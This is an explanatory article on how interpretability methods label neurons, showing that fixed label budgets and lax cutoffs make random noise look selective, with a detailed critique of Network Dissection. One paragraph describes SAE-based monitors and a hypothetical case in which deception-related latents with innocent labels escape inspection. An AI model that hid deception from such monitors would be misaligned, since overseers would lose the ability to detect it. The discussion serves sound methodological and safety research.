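# Fixed label budgets per neuron and the false appearance of selectivity

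## How units get labels and what selectivity means

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights, the numbers used in those layers, through many small adjustments, and nobody specifies what each intermediate part of the network is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. One common approach is to label the parts one at a time, for example by saying that one neuron responds to dogs and another to legal clauses.

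Units get their labels from a matching procedure. Many such procedures give every unit the same number of labels, either its best one or its best five, even when the best match is poor. Readers can easily assume that a unit with one label has only one function, but the same procedure would also give one label to a unit in an untrained network. No published experiment appears to vary the number of labels per unit and compare how specialised the units then look with a baseline that has no specialisation. The evidence comes from separate experiments on image classifiers, language models and a few other networks, each testing part of the argument.

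### Units and their activations

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any scalar function of a network's inputs, so each input gives the unit one number, called its activation. The simplest unit is a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers reaching it and passes the result through a nonlinear function. In convolutional networks, an architecture for images, the usual unit is a channel, which responds to the same small pattern at every position and so yields a grid of numbers. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) averages the grid to get a single activation per image. A unit can also be a direction, a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. Its activation is the dot product v·h, where v is the list of weights and h is the list of the layer's activations. A single neuron is a direction in which every weight but one is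 zero.

To study a unit, researchers run n inputs through the network and record the unit's activation on each, which gives a list of n numbers. A concept, meaning a property of inputs that people can name, gets a list of the same length, with a 1 wherever the concept is present and a 0 elsewhere. These labels may come from human annotators, an existing labelled dataset or another model's guesses. An entry may stand for a whole image, a single pixel or a single token (one of the word fragments in which language models read text). Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 earlier studies whose evaluations look quite different and showed that all of them can be expressed as comparisons of these two lists.

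Neurons are often awkward units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so their directions must overlap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

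A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to find better units. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. An encoder maps the activations h to a longer list z, usually several times as long, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. In its basic form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and only a few latents are active on any one input. Researchers hope that a latent will respond to one coherent concept where a neuron responds to several. Nothing in the formula refers to concepts, though. Latents come out of training as unlabelled as neurons do, and someone still has to find out what each of them responds to.

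### Four choices in a labelling method

Any labelling procedure involves a concept list, a score, a search and an assignment rule.

The concept list determines which labels are possible. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) uses images in which annotators have outlined each object or part. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes CLIP-Dissect as using the 20,000 most common English words and matching them to images with CLIP, a model that represents words and images in the same space. Other methods have no list and use a language model to write a free description. A list can easily be too coarse. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) scores vision neurons against the classes of an image dataset, and acknowledges that these classes may miss neurons that respond cleanly to a texture or part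 found in many classes.

The score measures how well a unit's activations match a concept. The search determines how many candidates get a score. It may go through the list once, combine entries with logical operators, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", or use a language model to guess labels from the passages that activate the unit most. A wider search finds better labels, but it also raises the best score that can arise by chance. The assignment rule then turns scores into labels. Papers tend to discuss this rule least, though a unit's apparent selectivity depends directly on it.

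### Precision, recall, IoU and AUC

Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example that works for all four scores. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active on the first three. Suppose its activations are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, anything above 0.5 counts as active, and the candidate label is "dog".

- Precision is the share of the unit's active inputs that show the concept: 2 of 3, or 0.67.
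- Recall is the share of the concept's inputs on which the unit is active: 2 of 2, or 1.
- IoU, intersection over union, divides the inputs that are active and show the concept by those that do either: 2 of 3, or 0.67.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random input with the concept gets a higher activation than a random input without it: 7 of 8 pairs, or 0.88, where 0.5 is chance.

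The label "pet" gets 1 on every score. "Animal" has a precision of 1 as well, since every active picture does show an animal, but its recall and IoU are only 0.5. Precision alone therefore cannot separate "pet" from "animal", and recall alone cannot separate "pet" from "dog". (These definitions treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which is the usual convention. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the unit, and so use the two names the other way round.)

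Rare concepts cause a bigger problem than six pictures can show, because a unit can have a high AUC for a concept that most of its top images lack. Suppose ten of 10,000 images contain a harp, and a unit ranks those ten in places 101 to 110. Each harp image outranks all but 100 of the 9,990 images without a harp, so the AUC is 0.99. But 100 of the unit's top 110 images have no harp.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this weakness by randomly adding positive labels to a concept until it had twice as many, which should lower the score of a label that had been right. IoU and correlation fell for more than 99 percent of units, and AUC fell for 59 percent. The share of a unit's top inputs that show the concept never fell. Researchers obtain this last measure when they show people the images that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits. Kopf and colleagues also point out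 that these images come from the extreme tail of the unit's activations and may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

### Budget or threshold

A label budget gives every unit its k best-scoring concepts, whatever the scores are. A threshold rule gives a unit every concept whose score passes a cutoff, so a unit may get none, one or many. The invented IoU scores below show how much the resulting labels can differ.

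| Unit | dog | grass | wheel | sky | stripes | Budget of 1 | Cutoff of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | dog | dog |
| B | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.03 | grass | grass, sky, wheel |
| C | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | wheel | none |

With a budget of one label per unit, the layer appears to have three specialists, one each for dogs, grass and wheels. With the cutoff, it has one specialist, one unit that responds about equally to three things, and one that matches nothing on the list. With a budget of three, even unit A is labeled "stripes" and "grass" as well as "dog". Under a budget, the researcher sets the number of labels per unit, so that number cannot count as evidence about the units.

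The threshold rule's weakness is that someone has to choose the cutoff. At 0.20, unit B loses the label "wheel". At 0.025, unit C gains three labels, and so would many units that respond to nothing in particular, for the same reason that a layer of pure noise can collect labels. Some methods, such as Network Dissection, combine the rules and report a unit's best concept only if it passes a cutoff. A budget is reasonable for browsing, where a person wants a first guess at every unit and will check it, but it is an error to read those guesses as findings about selectivity.

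*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) notes that most methods for describing neurons in language models give each neuron a single description. In the best-known early case, Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that a language model predicted from the explanation. Every neuron got a label, but keeping only explanations that scored at least 0.8 would leave about 1,000 neurons labeled, or roughly one in 300. Some of the low scores may come from errors by the predicting model, as Feldhus and Kopf's criticism of the method implies, but a reader who sees only the explanations can't tell which neurons they describe well.

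### A fitting label, a selective unit, a monosemantic unit

A label fits a unit if the score for that unit and concept is high. Selectivity is the degree to which a unit responds to one concept and not to others, so a claim about selectivity also requires the other concepts' scores. "Grass" fits unit B about as well as anything does, but unit B is not selective for grass. A monosemantic unit responds to only one coherent concept, so a claim that a unit is monosemantic covers everything it responds to, including things that are not on the list of concepts. A unit that is active on dogs and typewriters will look selective for dogs if the list doesn't include typewriters.

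A unit can also be monosemantic without being selective for a particular concept. The pet unit is not selective for dogs, since it responds to cats nearly as much, but it is monosemantic if "pet" counts as one concept. Whether it counts is partly a matter of choice. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) state in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that monosemanticity has no agreed operational definition. They give the example of a unit for cats and dogs, which is monosemantic at the level of mammals and polysemantic at the level of species. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds to two concepts and changing its activation also changes the model's behaviour on both.

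Researchers often measure one of these properties and report another. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) takes the 20 images that activate a neuron most strongly, has a language model write one sentence about what they share, and defines the neuron's monosemanticity as the share of those images that match the sentence. Monosemanticity averaged 0.83 over 430 neurons, which were chosen beforehand because their strongest images resembled each other. This is good evidence that the sentences fit the top images, but it doesn't show what else the neurons respond to at lower activations.

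*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) instead has a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how clearly a scored list of concepts points to a single theme. The rating depends on the list's length, and a list of one concept could hardly fail to rate highly. Dravid and colleagues measured a similar effect with images. They showed a model between 2 and 50 of the images that most strongly activated each neuron. The share of neurons it classified as monosemantic fell as the number of images rose, although the gap between the two groups of neurons they were comparing held steady. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) scores how similar the items that activate a unit are to one another, which it distinguishes from whether the unit's label makes sense.

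People who monitor or edit a model through its units need to know what each unit responds to. Barez and colleagues describe monitors that raise an alert when particular SAE latents become active, and an editing method, PISCES, that identifies the latents associated with a dangerous concept and uses them to alter the model's weights. If the label "explosives" fits a latent's strongest inputs but the latent also responds to cookery, the monitor will raise false alarms and the edit may damage harmless knowledge. If the latent is active on only some mentions of explosives, the monitor will miss the rest without warning. Barez and colleagues also consider a team that inspects the 1,000 latents whose labels look most relevant to deception, finds no harmful effect and declares the model safer, while unexamined latents with innocent labels contribute to the deception. A table with one label per unit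 makes that mistake easy because every row is filled, so nothing appears to be missing.

### Null baselines

Researchers can find out how much of a good fit or high selectivity comes from the procedure itself by running the same procedure where the claimed structure is absent. The result is a null baseline.

Using random directions means replacing the network's own units with randomly drawn vectors, which Barez and colleagues recommend as one baseline for interpretability work. An untrained network has the same architecture but random weights, so it has learned no concepts. Dravid and colleagues ran their neuron-matching procedure on such networks. Shuffling labels keeps the real activations but randomly reassigns the concept labels to inputs. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) applies the same idea to a monosemanticity score by permuting the numerical representations of the images used to compute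 the score.

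## What label rules do to a layer of random noise

The simplest null baseline uses a random number generator instead of a network. In this invented example, the generator produces a new activation for every unit in a layer of 512 on each of 10,000 inputs, regardless of what the inputs contain. The concept list has 1,000 entries, and each concept is present on 100 inputs chosen at random, independently of the other concepts. We therefore know that no unit responds to any concept and that every label is false.

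### The best of 1,000 chance scores

Suppose the score is AUC. For one unit and one concept, it compares the 100 inputs that have the concept with the 9,900 that don't, and a random unit should win about half of these comparisons. The Mann–Whitney U test, an old test of whether one group of numbers tends to exceed another, counts the same comparisons. Its theory gives the standard deviation of the AUC when unit and concept are unrelated:

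√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

where m is the number of inputs with the concept and n the number without it. With m = 100 and n = 9,900, this comes to 0.029, so about 95 percent of scores fall between 0.44 and 0.56.

A researcher who chose one concept in advance would usually see a score close to chance, but a labelling method keeps the best of 1,000 scores. If F(x) is the probability that one score falls below x, the probability that all 1,000 do is F(x)¹⁰⁰⁰. At x = 0.59, F(x) is about 0.999 and 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so 63 percent of the units will have at least one concept that scores above 0.59. The average winning score is also about 0.59, and few if any of the 512 winners will fall below 0.57. With a budget of one label per unit, every unit gets a label, and all 512 appear to specialise in a concept.

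A longer list of concepts raises the best AUC, but slowly. The best of 20 concepts would average 0.55, and the best of 20,000, the size of CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary, would average about 0.62. This kind of search can't produce an AUC of 0.9 from pure noise.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which labels each neuron with the concept, or logical combination of concepts, that has the highest AUC. The data were 50,000 images, 50 in each of 1,000 classes, plus 473 broader categories made from those classes. The paper also reports a p-value from the Mann–Whitney test, which is the probability of an AUC at least as far from 0.5 if the neuron's activations were unrelated to the concept. For one neuron, it contrasts a poor label (p = 0.35) with INVERT's labels (all p < 0.005).

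Noise would usually pass that test too. With only 50 images per class, the standard deviation rises to 0.041, so the best of 1,000 classes would average about 0.63 on a random unit. About 92 percent of random units would have a winning label with a p-value below 0.005, because the test doesn't account for choosing the winner from 1,000 classes. INVERT's strongest labels are still well above chance, with one neuron reaching 0.96 for a combination of three kinds of vehicle, but the p-value does little to separate weak labels from chance.

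The same formula gives rare concepts an advantage because their scores vary more by chance. For a concept with 500 images in the same data, the standard deviation would be 0.013, a third of the figure for a single class. Bykov and colleagues found that a single class usually had the highest AUC unless they set a minimum concept size. Real neurons may well have narrow preferences, but chance alone would push the result in the same direction.

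### A stricter cutoff makes noise look purer

Now drop the budget and give each unit every concept with a p-value below 0.001, counting only scores above 0.5. This puts the AUC cutoff at 0.59. Each unit has 1,000 chances of a false label, each with a probability of one in 1,000, so it gets one false label on average. The number per unit closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare independent events:

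P(j labels) = λʲe^(−λ) / j!

where λ is the average number of labels per unit. With λ = 1, 37 percent of units get no label, 37 percent get exactly one and 26 percent get more.

The cutoff improves on the budget because it leaves 188 units unlabelled. But 58 percent of the labelled units have exactly one label, so anyone who took a single label as a sign of monosemanticity would conclude that most of them are monosemantic, even though the layer is random noise.

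A stricter cutoff reduces the number of false labels, but the units that still have labels look more selective, because fewer of them get a second label by chance. If λ is the mean number of labels per unit, the share of labelled units with exactly one label is λ / (e^λ − 1), which rises towards 1 as λ falls.

| Cutoff (p below) | AUC cutoff | Labels per unit | Units with none | Units with one | Units with more | Share of labelled units with one |
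|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.580 | 3 | 25 | 76 | 410 | 16% |
| 0.001 | 0.590 | 1 | 188 | 188 | 135 | 58% |
| 0.0001 | 0.608 | 0.1 | 463 | 46 | 2 | 95% |
| 0.00001 | 0.624 | 0.01 | 507 | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |

The counts are rounded expected values. A researcher who moved the cutoff from 0.003 to 0.0001 would see apparent monosemanticity rise from 16 to 95 percent with no change in the units. The number of labelled units is much more informative. At the 0.0001 cutoff, chance alone would produce about 49, so a real layer with 300 would have far more than chance explains, whatever share of them had a single label.

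### Correcting for 512,000 tests

Pairing 512 units with 1,000 concepts makes 512,000 tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study that shows what can happen when researchers don't correct for the number of tests. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in them. The 2025 paper deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. Using 300 film-review sentences, it correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the sentences are positive or negative. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05, but they would not be expected to remain significant after a correction.

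The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the probability of even one false label in the whole layer at or below 5 percent, each p-value must be below 0.05 / 512,000, or about one in ten million. This threshold corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65, which is 5.2 standard deviations above chance. The 5 percent limit holds even if the tests are not independent. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applies the Mann–Whitney test to real scene-recognition neurons, and *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses a Bonferroni correction for neurons in models of tabular data.

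Stricter cutoffs miss some correct labels. If a unit favours a concept with a true AUC of 0.62, a cutoff of p below 0.001 would detect it about six times in seven, and the Bonferroni cutoff about one time in seven. A concept with a true AUC of 0.70 would pass even the Bonferroni cutoff more than nine times in ten.

More data would lower the corrected cutoff, to about 0.58 if every concept had 400 examples among 40,000 inputs. A researcher can also choose each unit's best concept on one set of inputs and test only that concept on a second set. This leaves 512 tests, and with 10,000 new inputs the corrected cutoff falls to 0.61. With enough inputs, however, even an AUC of 0.52 becomes statistically significant, though a unit with that AUC would be a very poor detector of the concept.

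The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict alternative that controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false labels among the accepted ones. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank i at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/N, and accepts every label up to that rank. It can still reject most results with p-values below 0.05. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) reports 60 tests of whether particular edits to a language model's instructions go with better or worse performance. Chance alone would produce about three p-values below 0.05. Eleven tests had them, but only two survived the procedure.

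Controlling the share of false labels doesn't control the share of false claims about units. Suppose 100 of the 512 units are polysemantic, each with ten strong concepts, and the other 412 are noise. The procedure would accept the 1,000 true labels and about 52 false ones, so about 5 percent of the labels would be false, as intended. But about 42 of the false labels would be on noise units, nearly always one to a unit. The layer would then have about 140 labelled units, and the 38 or so with a single label, which someone looking for monosemantic units would pick out, would all be noise.

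### What a budget cuts off and what it adds

A budget misrepresents selectivity even when every score is exact. In the earlier table of invented IoU scores, a budget of one made unit B look selective, and a budget of three gave unit A two weak extra labels. With a list of 1,000 concepts, such extra labels arise by chance alone. For example, suppose one of the noise units is replaced with a unit that has an AUC of 0.95 for dogs and whose activations are unrelated to the other 999 concepts. With a budget of five, its labels will be "dog" and four concepts that score 0.58 or 0.59 by chance.

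*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a weak extra label. Its method inferred two concepts, a curly dense coat and a small round beard, from the images that most strongly activate one neuron in an image classifier. When the neuron was tested on each concept, its activation rate was 0.98 for the coat and 0.26 for the beard, a difference that a list of the two labels would not show.

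Under a fixed budget, a neuron also gets a label when the right concept is missing from the list. INVERT first labelled one neuron "African chameleon". After Bykov and colleagues added images with Chinese watermarks and a matching concept to the data, INVERT labelled the same neuron "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) came closest to varying the budget on real neurons. They studied a layer of 64 neurons in a network that classifies scenes. Fifty of the neurons responded to at least one of the 1,370 images. For each of these neurons, a logic-based program searched a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia classes for labels that separate images activating the neuron strongly from those activating it weakly or not at all. The program ranked labels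 by coverage, the share of these images that a label puts on the correct side.

Dalal and colleagues then tested the top three labels on new images found by searching the web for each label. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80 percent of its images drove the neuron to at least 80 percent of its earlier maximum. Twenty of the 50 first-ranked labels passed, as did 14 of the second-ranked and 13 of the third-ranked. Coverage was of little use in predicting the failures, since every first-ranked label scored above 0.96. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its new images activated the neuron.

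Coverage can be this misleading because it gives a label credit for excluding images that activate the neuron weakly. If ten images activate a neuron strongly and 990 weakly, a label that fits none of the 1,000 images has a coverage of 0.99.

A budget of one gives each of the 50 neurons a single label. When only confirmed labels among the top three are counted, 27 neurons have none, seven have one, eight have two and eight have three. Three neurons have a confirmed label only in second or third place, which a budget of one would miss. For one of them, "night table" failed and "pillow" passed.

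Even these counts are a poor measure of selectivity. Some labels are near-duplicates. One neuron's labels are "road", "route" and "road", so three confirmed labels need not mean three concepts. Other neurons respond to almost anything. One exceeded the activation threshold on 99 percent of the "mountain" images, but also on 89 percent of the images for other neurons' labels. A random label might well have passed for that neuron, and Dalal and colleagues did not test random labels or an untrained network to find out how often this happens.

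They also compared lists of 10 and 20 labels in an earlier, exploratory experiment and found little difference in how often the neurons responded. But they searched for images with the whole list at once, on a network that had not finished training, and they warn readers to treat the result cautiously.

### Why chance labels can share a theme

With a budget of five, a unit in the invented layer might get the labels "harp, tractor, soup, zebra, ceiling", and a reader would probably suspect that something was wrong. But real concepts are related, which makes the labels of a random direction much more convincing.

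Let cⱼ be the average activation vector over inputs with concept j minus the average over inputs without it. Let d be a random direction whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product d·cⱼ is how much more active the direction is, on average, when the concept is present, and it can serve as a score. Across many random directions, the scores for concepts i and j vary together as follows:

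Cov(d·cᵢ, d·cⱼ) = cᵢ·cⱼ

This holds because the entries of d are independent, so the cross terms average to zero. If the concept vectors have length 1, the right-hand side is their cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two vectors align. Concepts that the network represents similarly therefore tend to get similar scores, even though the direction was drawn without regard to what they have in common.

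Suppose the vectors for "spaniel" and "terrier" have a similarity of 0.8, and a random direction scores "spaniel" three standard deviations above average. The expected score for "terrier" is then 2.4 standard deviations above average, and it has about a 75 percent chance of exceeding two, compared with about 2 percent for an unrelated concept. If all 1,000 concepts came in families of ten this similar, a rough calculation suggests that about three of a random direction's top five labels would typically come from one family. If the concepts were independent, at least two of the five would share a family less than a tenth of the time.

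A list with three breeds of dog at the top looks like evidence for a dog unit. A rating of how clearly a list points to one theme, like the one in *From Weights to Concepts*, would tend to be high for such a list. The Poisson figures also change, because the average number of false labels stays the same but the labels cluster, so more noise units get none and others get several related ones. Anyone who sensibly merges "spaniel" and "terrier" into "dog" would then count many of the units with several labels as monosemantic.

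Inputs can also create a false appearance of selectivity. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) attributes the patterns that people find in a direction's top sentences mainly to local geometry, meaning that the sentences lie close together in the model's activation space and so resemble one another. People also found patterns for 82 percent of random directions, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

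Statistical correction does not remove this problem. The invented units did not respond to their inputs, but a random direction in a trained network is a mixture of neurons that do. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions, its activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and each of 1,000 concepts shifts them by 6 along a different direction. A concept typically shifts the activation along a random direction by 6/√512, or 0.27. The concept that raises it most, out of the 1,000, shifts it by about 0.86. If the activations are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUC of 0.73, well above the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.65. The label is correct, since the direction is more active on that concept, but almost any other direction would have an equally good label.

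A fairer test compares the real layer with other layers that lack the claimed structure. *The Dead Salmons* describes one such test, in which the researcher runs the whole method on B randomised versions of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

In one experiment, *The Dead Salmons* trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. The classifiers for every layer did far better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

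With B randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value in this test is 1/(B + 1). Testing 512,000 labels separately at the 5 percent level with a Bonferroni correction would therefore require more than ten million randomised networks. Testing whether a layer has unusually many selective units involves only one comparison, so 20 randomised networks are enough at the same level.

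## Network Dissection: one label per unit and a cutoff of 0.04

In the mid-2010s, researchers usually worked out what a unit responded to by looking at the images that activated it most, which took too long for networks with thousands of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labeling of units in image classifiers in *Network Dissection*. They also ran their method on randomly rotated layers and an untrained network, an early test of whether such labels are better than chance.

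### From activations to a label

The concepts come from Broden, a dataset that combines several collections of images in which annotators had outlined objects, parts and materials. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a slide presentation by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, lists 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts in the dataset. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for one on a black cat's leg. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and a program gives every pixel one of eleven colour names.

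The method treats each channel as if its job were to outline a concept:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's grid of activations.
2. Find the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions, counting all images together.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image and mark the area that reaches this level. The marked area is the unit's mask.
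4. For each concept, calculate the IoU between the mask and the areas that show the concept, adding up the pixels over all the images.
5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and otherwise leave it unlabelled.

Bau and colleagues measure the interpretability of a whole layer by counting the different concepts among its labels. They call this count the number of unique detectors. Ten units labelled "airplane" add only one to it.

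Network Dissection acknowledges that one unit may detect several concepts but keeps only the top one. This label omits part of what two of the paper's example units respond to. One channel in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, appears among the best dog units but also responds to horses. Another appears among the best airplane units but also responds to white ellipsoids. The count of unique detectors does not distinguish these channels from units that respond only to dogs or only to airplanes.

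### What an IoU of 0.04 means

The paper doesn't explain why the cutoff is 0.04, but simple arithmetic shows what it demands. Suppose a unit's mask covers a share m of all pixels, a concept covers a share q, and the two overlap on a share o. Then:

IoU = o / (m + q − o)

Step 2 sets m at 0.005. If the mask is unrelated to the concept, their overlap averages mq, so the IoU is about mq / (m + q − mq), which is always below m. An unrelated concept should therefore score below 0.005 on average, less than an eighth of the cutoff.

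The score is highest when the smaller area lies entirely inside the larger one. If the concept is larger than the mask, that maximum is m/q.

| Concept's share of pixels | Average IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask on the concept at an IoU of 0.04 | Share of the concept inside the mask at an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 8% | 8% |
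| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.50 | 12% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.0046 | 0.10 | 42% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.0048 | 0.05 | 81% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.0049 | 0.025 | out of reach | out of reach |

The cutoff is not trivial, but a unit can pass it without being a good detector. If a concept covers 0.5 percent of pixels, a unit can get the label even if 92 percent of its mask falls outside the concept and it misses 92 percent of the concept. A concept that covers 10 percent of pixels is much harder to match, because about four fifths of the mask must fall on it. A unit can never pass for a concept that covers more than 12.5 percent of pixels or less than 0.02 percent, however closely it follows the concept.

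The eleven colours divide all the pixels among them, so each covers 9 percent on average, and a colour of that size can score at most 0.055, just above the cutoff of 0.04. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found that one unit matched paintings best and another matched horses best with the usual masks, but both matched the colour brown best when the masks were much larger. They conclude that the units are sensitive to brown in general and to the more specific concept only at their strongest activations.

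A further reason may be that small masks limit the IoU of widespread concepts. If brown covered 20 percent of pixels, its highest possible IoU would be 0.025 with masks of 0.5 percent but 0.20 with masks of 4 percent. With the usual 0.5 percent masks, the 0.04 cutoff would rule out "brown" as a label even for a unit that responded only to brown.

These calculations simplify the method because they give the average score for one unrelated concept, whereas a unit's label is the highest-scoring of 1,197 concepts. An unrelated concept will sometimes score much higher by chance, especially if it is a scene, because scenes have only 38 images each on average.

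They also assume that the mask covers 0.5 percent of the pixels used to compute the IoU. That share can be larger for textures, because the IoU for a concept uses only images with labels from the same category, and at most about a tenth of Broden's images have texture labels. If all of a unit's strongest activations fell on those images, its mask would cover about 5 percent of their pixels. An unrelated texture would then score about 0.015 on average, and the best of the 47 textures would score higher. The cutoff may therefore be easier to pass by chance for textures than for objects.

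### Rotating the layer

Random directions in the trained network are a stricter baseline than unrelated masks. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that there was "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. If they were right, we would learn little about a particular unit from its label.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer. Suppose, for example, that a layer has two units, one active only on dogs and one active only on cars. A dog image gives the activations (1, 0) and a car image gives (0, 1). Rotating the layer by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The two images are as far apart as before, and the next layer could undo the rotation. But the first unit is now equally active on dogs and cars, and with a budget of one label per unit, it would still get a single label.

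The real layer was the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, after training on photographs of 205 kinds of scene. It has 256 units. Bau and colleagues filled a 256 × 256 matrix with random numbers and adjusted its rows to have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. Multiplying the layer's activations f(x) by this matrix Q gives 256 new units, each a weighted sum of all the old ones, with a typical weight of about 1/16. If g is the rest of the network, then

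g(Qᵀ(Q f(x))) = g(f(x))

so a network that reverses the rotation before the next layer gives exactly the same outputs.

The rotated layer had 80 percent fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the size of the rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on objects, and the count fell in both. To check that the rotated layer was still useful, they retrained the layers above it. Accuracy reached 51.7 percent, compared with 51.9 percent after the same retraining without a rotation.

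This is good evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' claim, at least for these networks. Individual units match Broden's concepts better than random directions do, and training must have produced that alignment. The cutoff was essential to finding it, because without one all 256 units would have had a label both before and after the rotation.

But the control checks whether units are special directions, not whether they are selective. A unit that responds strongly to both dogs and horses passes as easily as one that responds only to dogs. Random directions still produced a fifth as many unique detectors as the original units, and some rotated units would have convinced a person who looked only at their top images. Zhou and colleagues show a random combination whose strongest images consistently contain heads, although its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single head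 unit.

### The untrained network and the early checkpoint

The 2017 paper also includes an AlexNet with random weights, which comes last in both bar charts of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues give no number for it, but the lab's automatic reports on individual networks allow a rough estimate. One of these, MIT CSAIL's *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, describes another network with 256 units in the layer. That network is probably in the charts. If it is, the untrained AlexNet, which ranks below it, has at most 13 unique detectors.

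Two more reports from MIT CSAIL cover the scene-trained AlexNet at different points in training. *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes the network early in training, and *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes it at iteration 1,200,818. The share of units with a label rose only from 34 to 40 percent, while the number of different concepts more than doubled. Many of the early labels are textures, with several units each for "lined", "grid" and "waffled". Even with a cutoff, the number of labelled units can be a poor measure of how much a network has learned.

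Counting unique concepts avoids that problem, but Zhou and colleagues warn that it might favour large networks, because a layer with more units has more chances to match another concept. The two counts can also rank networks differently. In the slides, a ResNet trained on scenes has 774 object detectors covering 84 concepts, while one trained on objects has 858 covering only 75. Neither count includes any unit's second-best label.

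### How good are the detectors?

Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 30 percent, and considers the 4 percent cutoff surprisingly low and unexplained. Up to 37 units in one ResNet have the label "airplane", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each concept has its own unit. Freiesleben also objects that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the cutoff, but this seems mistaken, since the 774 object detectors in the slides are more than a third of the 2,048 units in the network's last convolutional layer.

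A unit can have a low IoU because its mask is smaller than the area its concept covers. The highest score among the 2017 examples is 0.293, for a train unit in ResNet. If trains covered 1.7 percent of the pixels, that would be about the highest score possible, even if the whole mask fell on trains. Most scores are much lower, though. Another of the examples, a train unit in VGG-16, scores 0.058, and many labels in the reports score only 0.04 or 0.05.

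Bau and colleagues partly anticipated the objection to the cutoff. They reported that changing it changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This supports the paper's comparisons between networks but doesn't help a reader decide whether a unit with an IoU of 0.05 for "lamp" is a lamp detector.

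Human raters also judged the labels. They saw 15 images with a unit's most active areas highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, they accepted 71 percent of the method's labels and 91 percent of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent.

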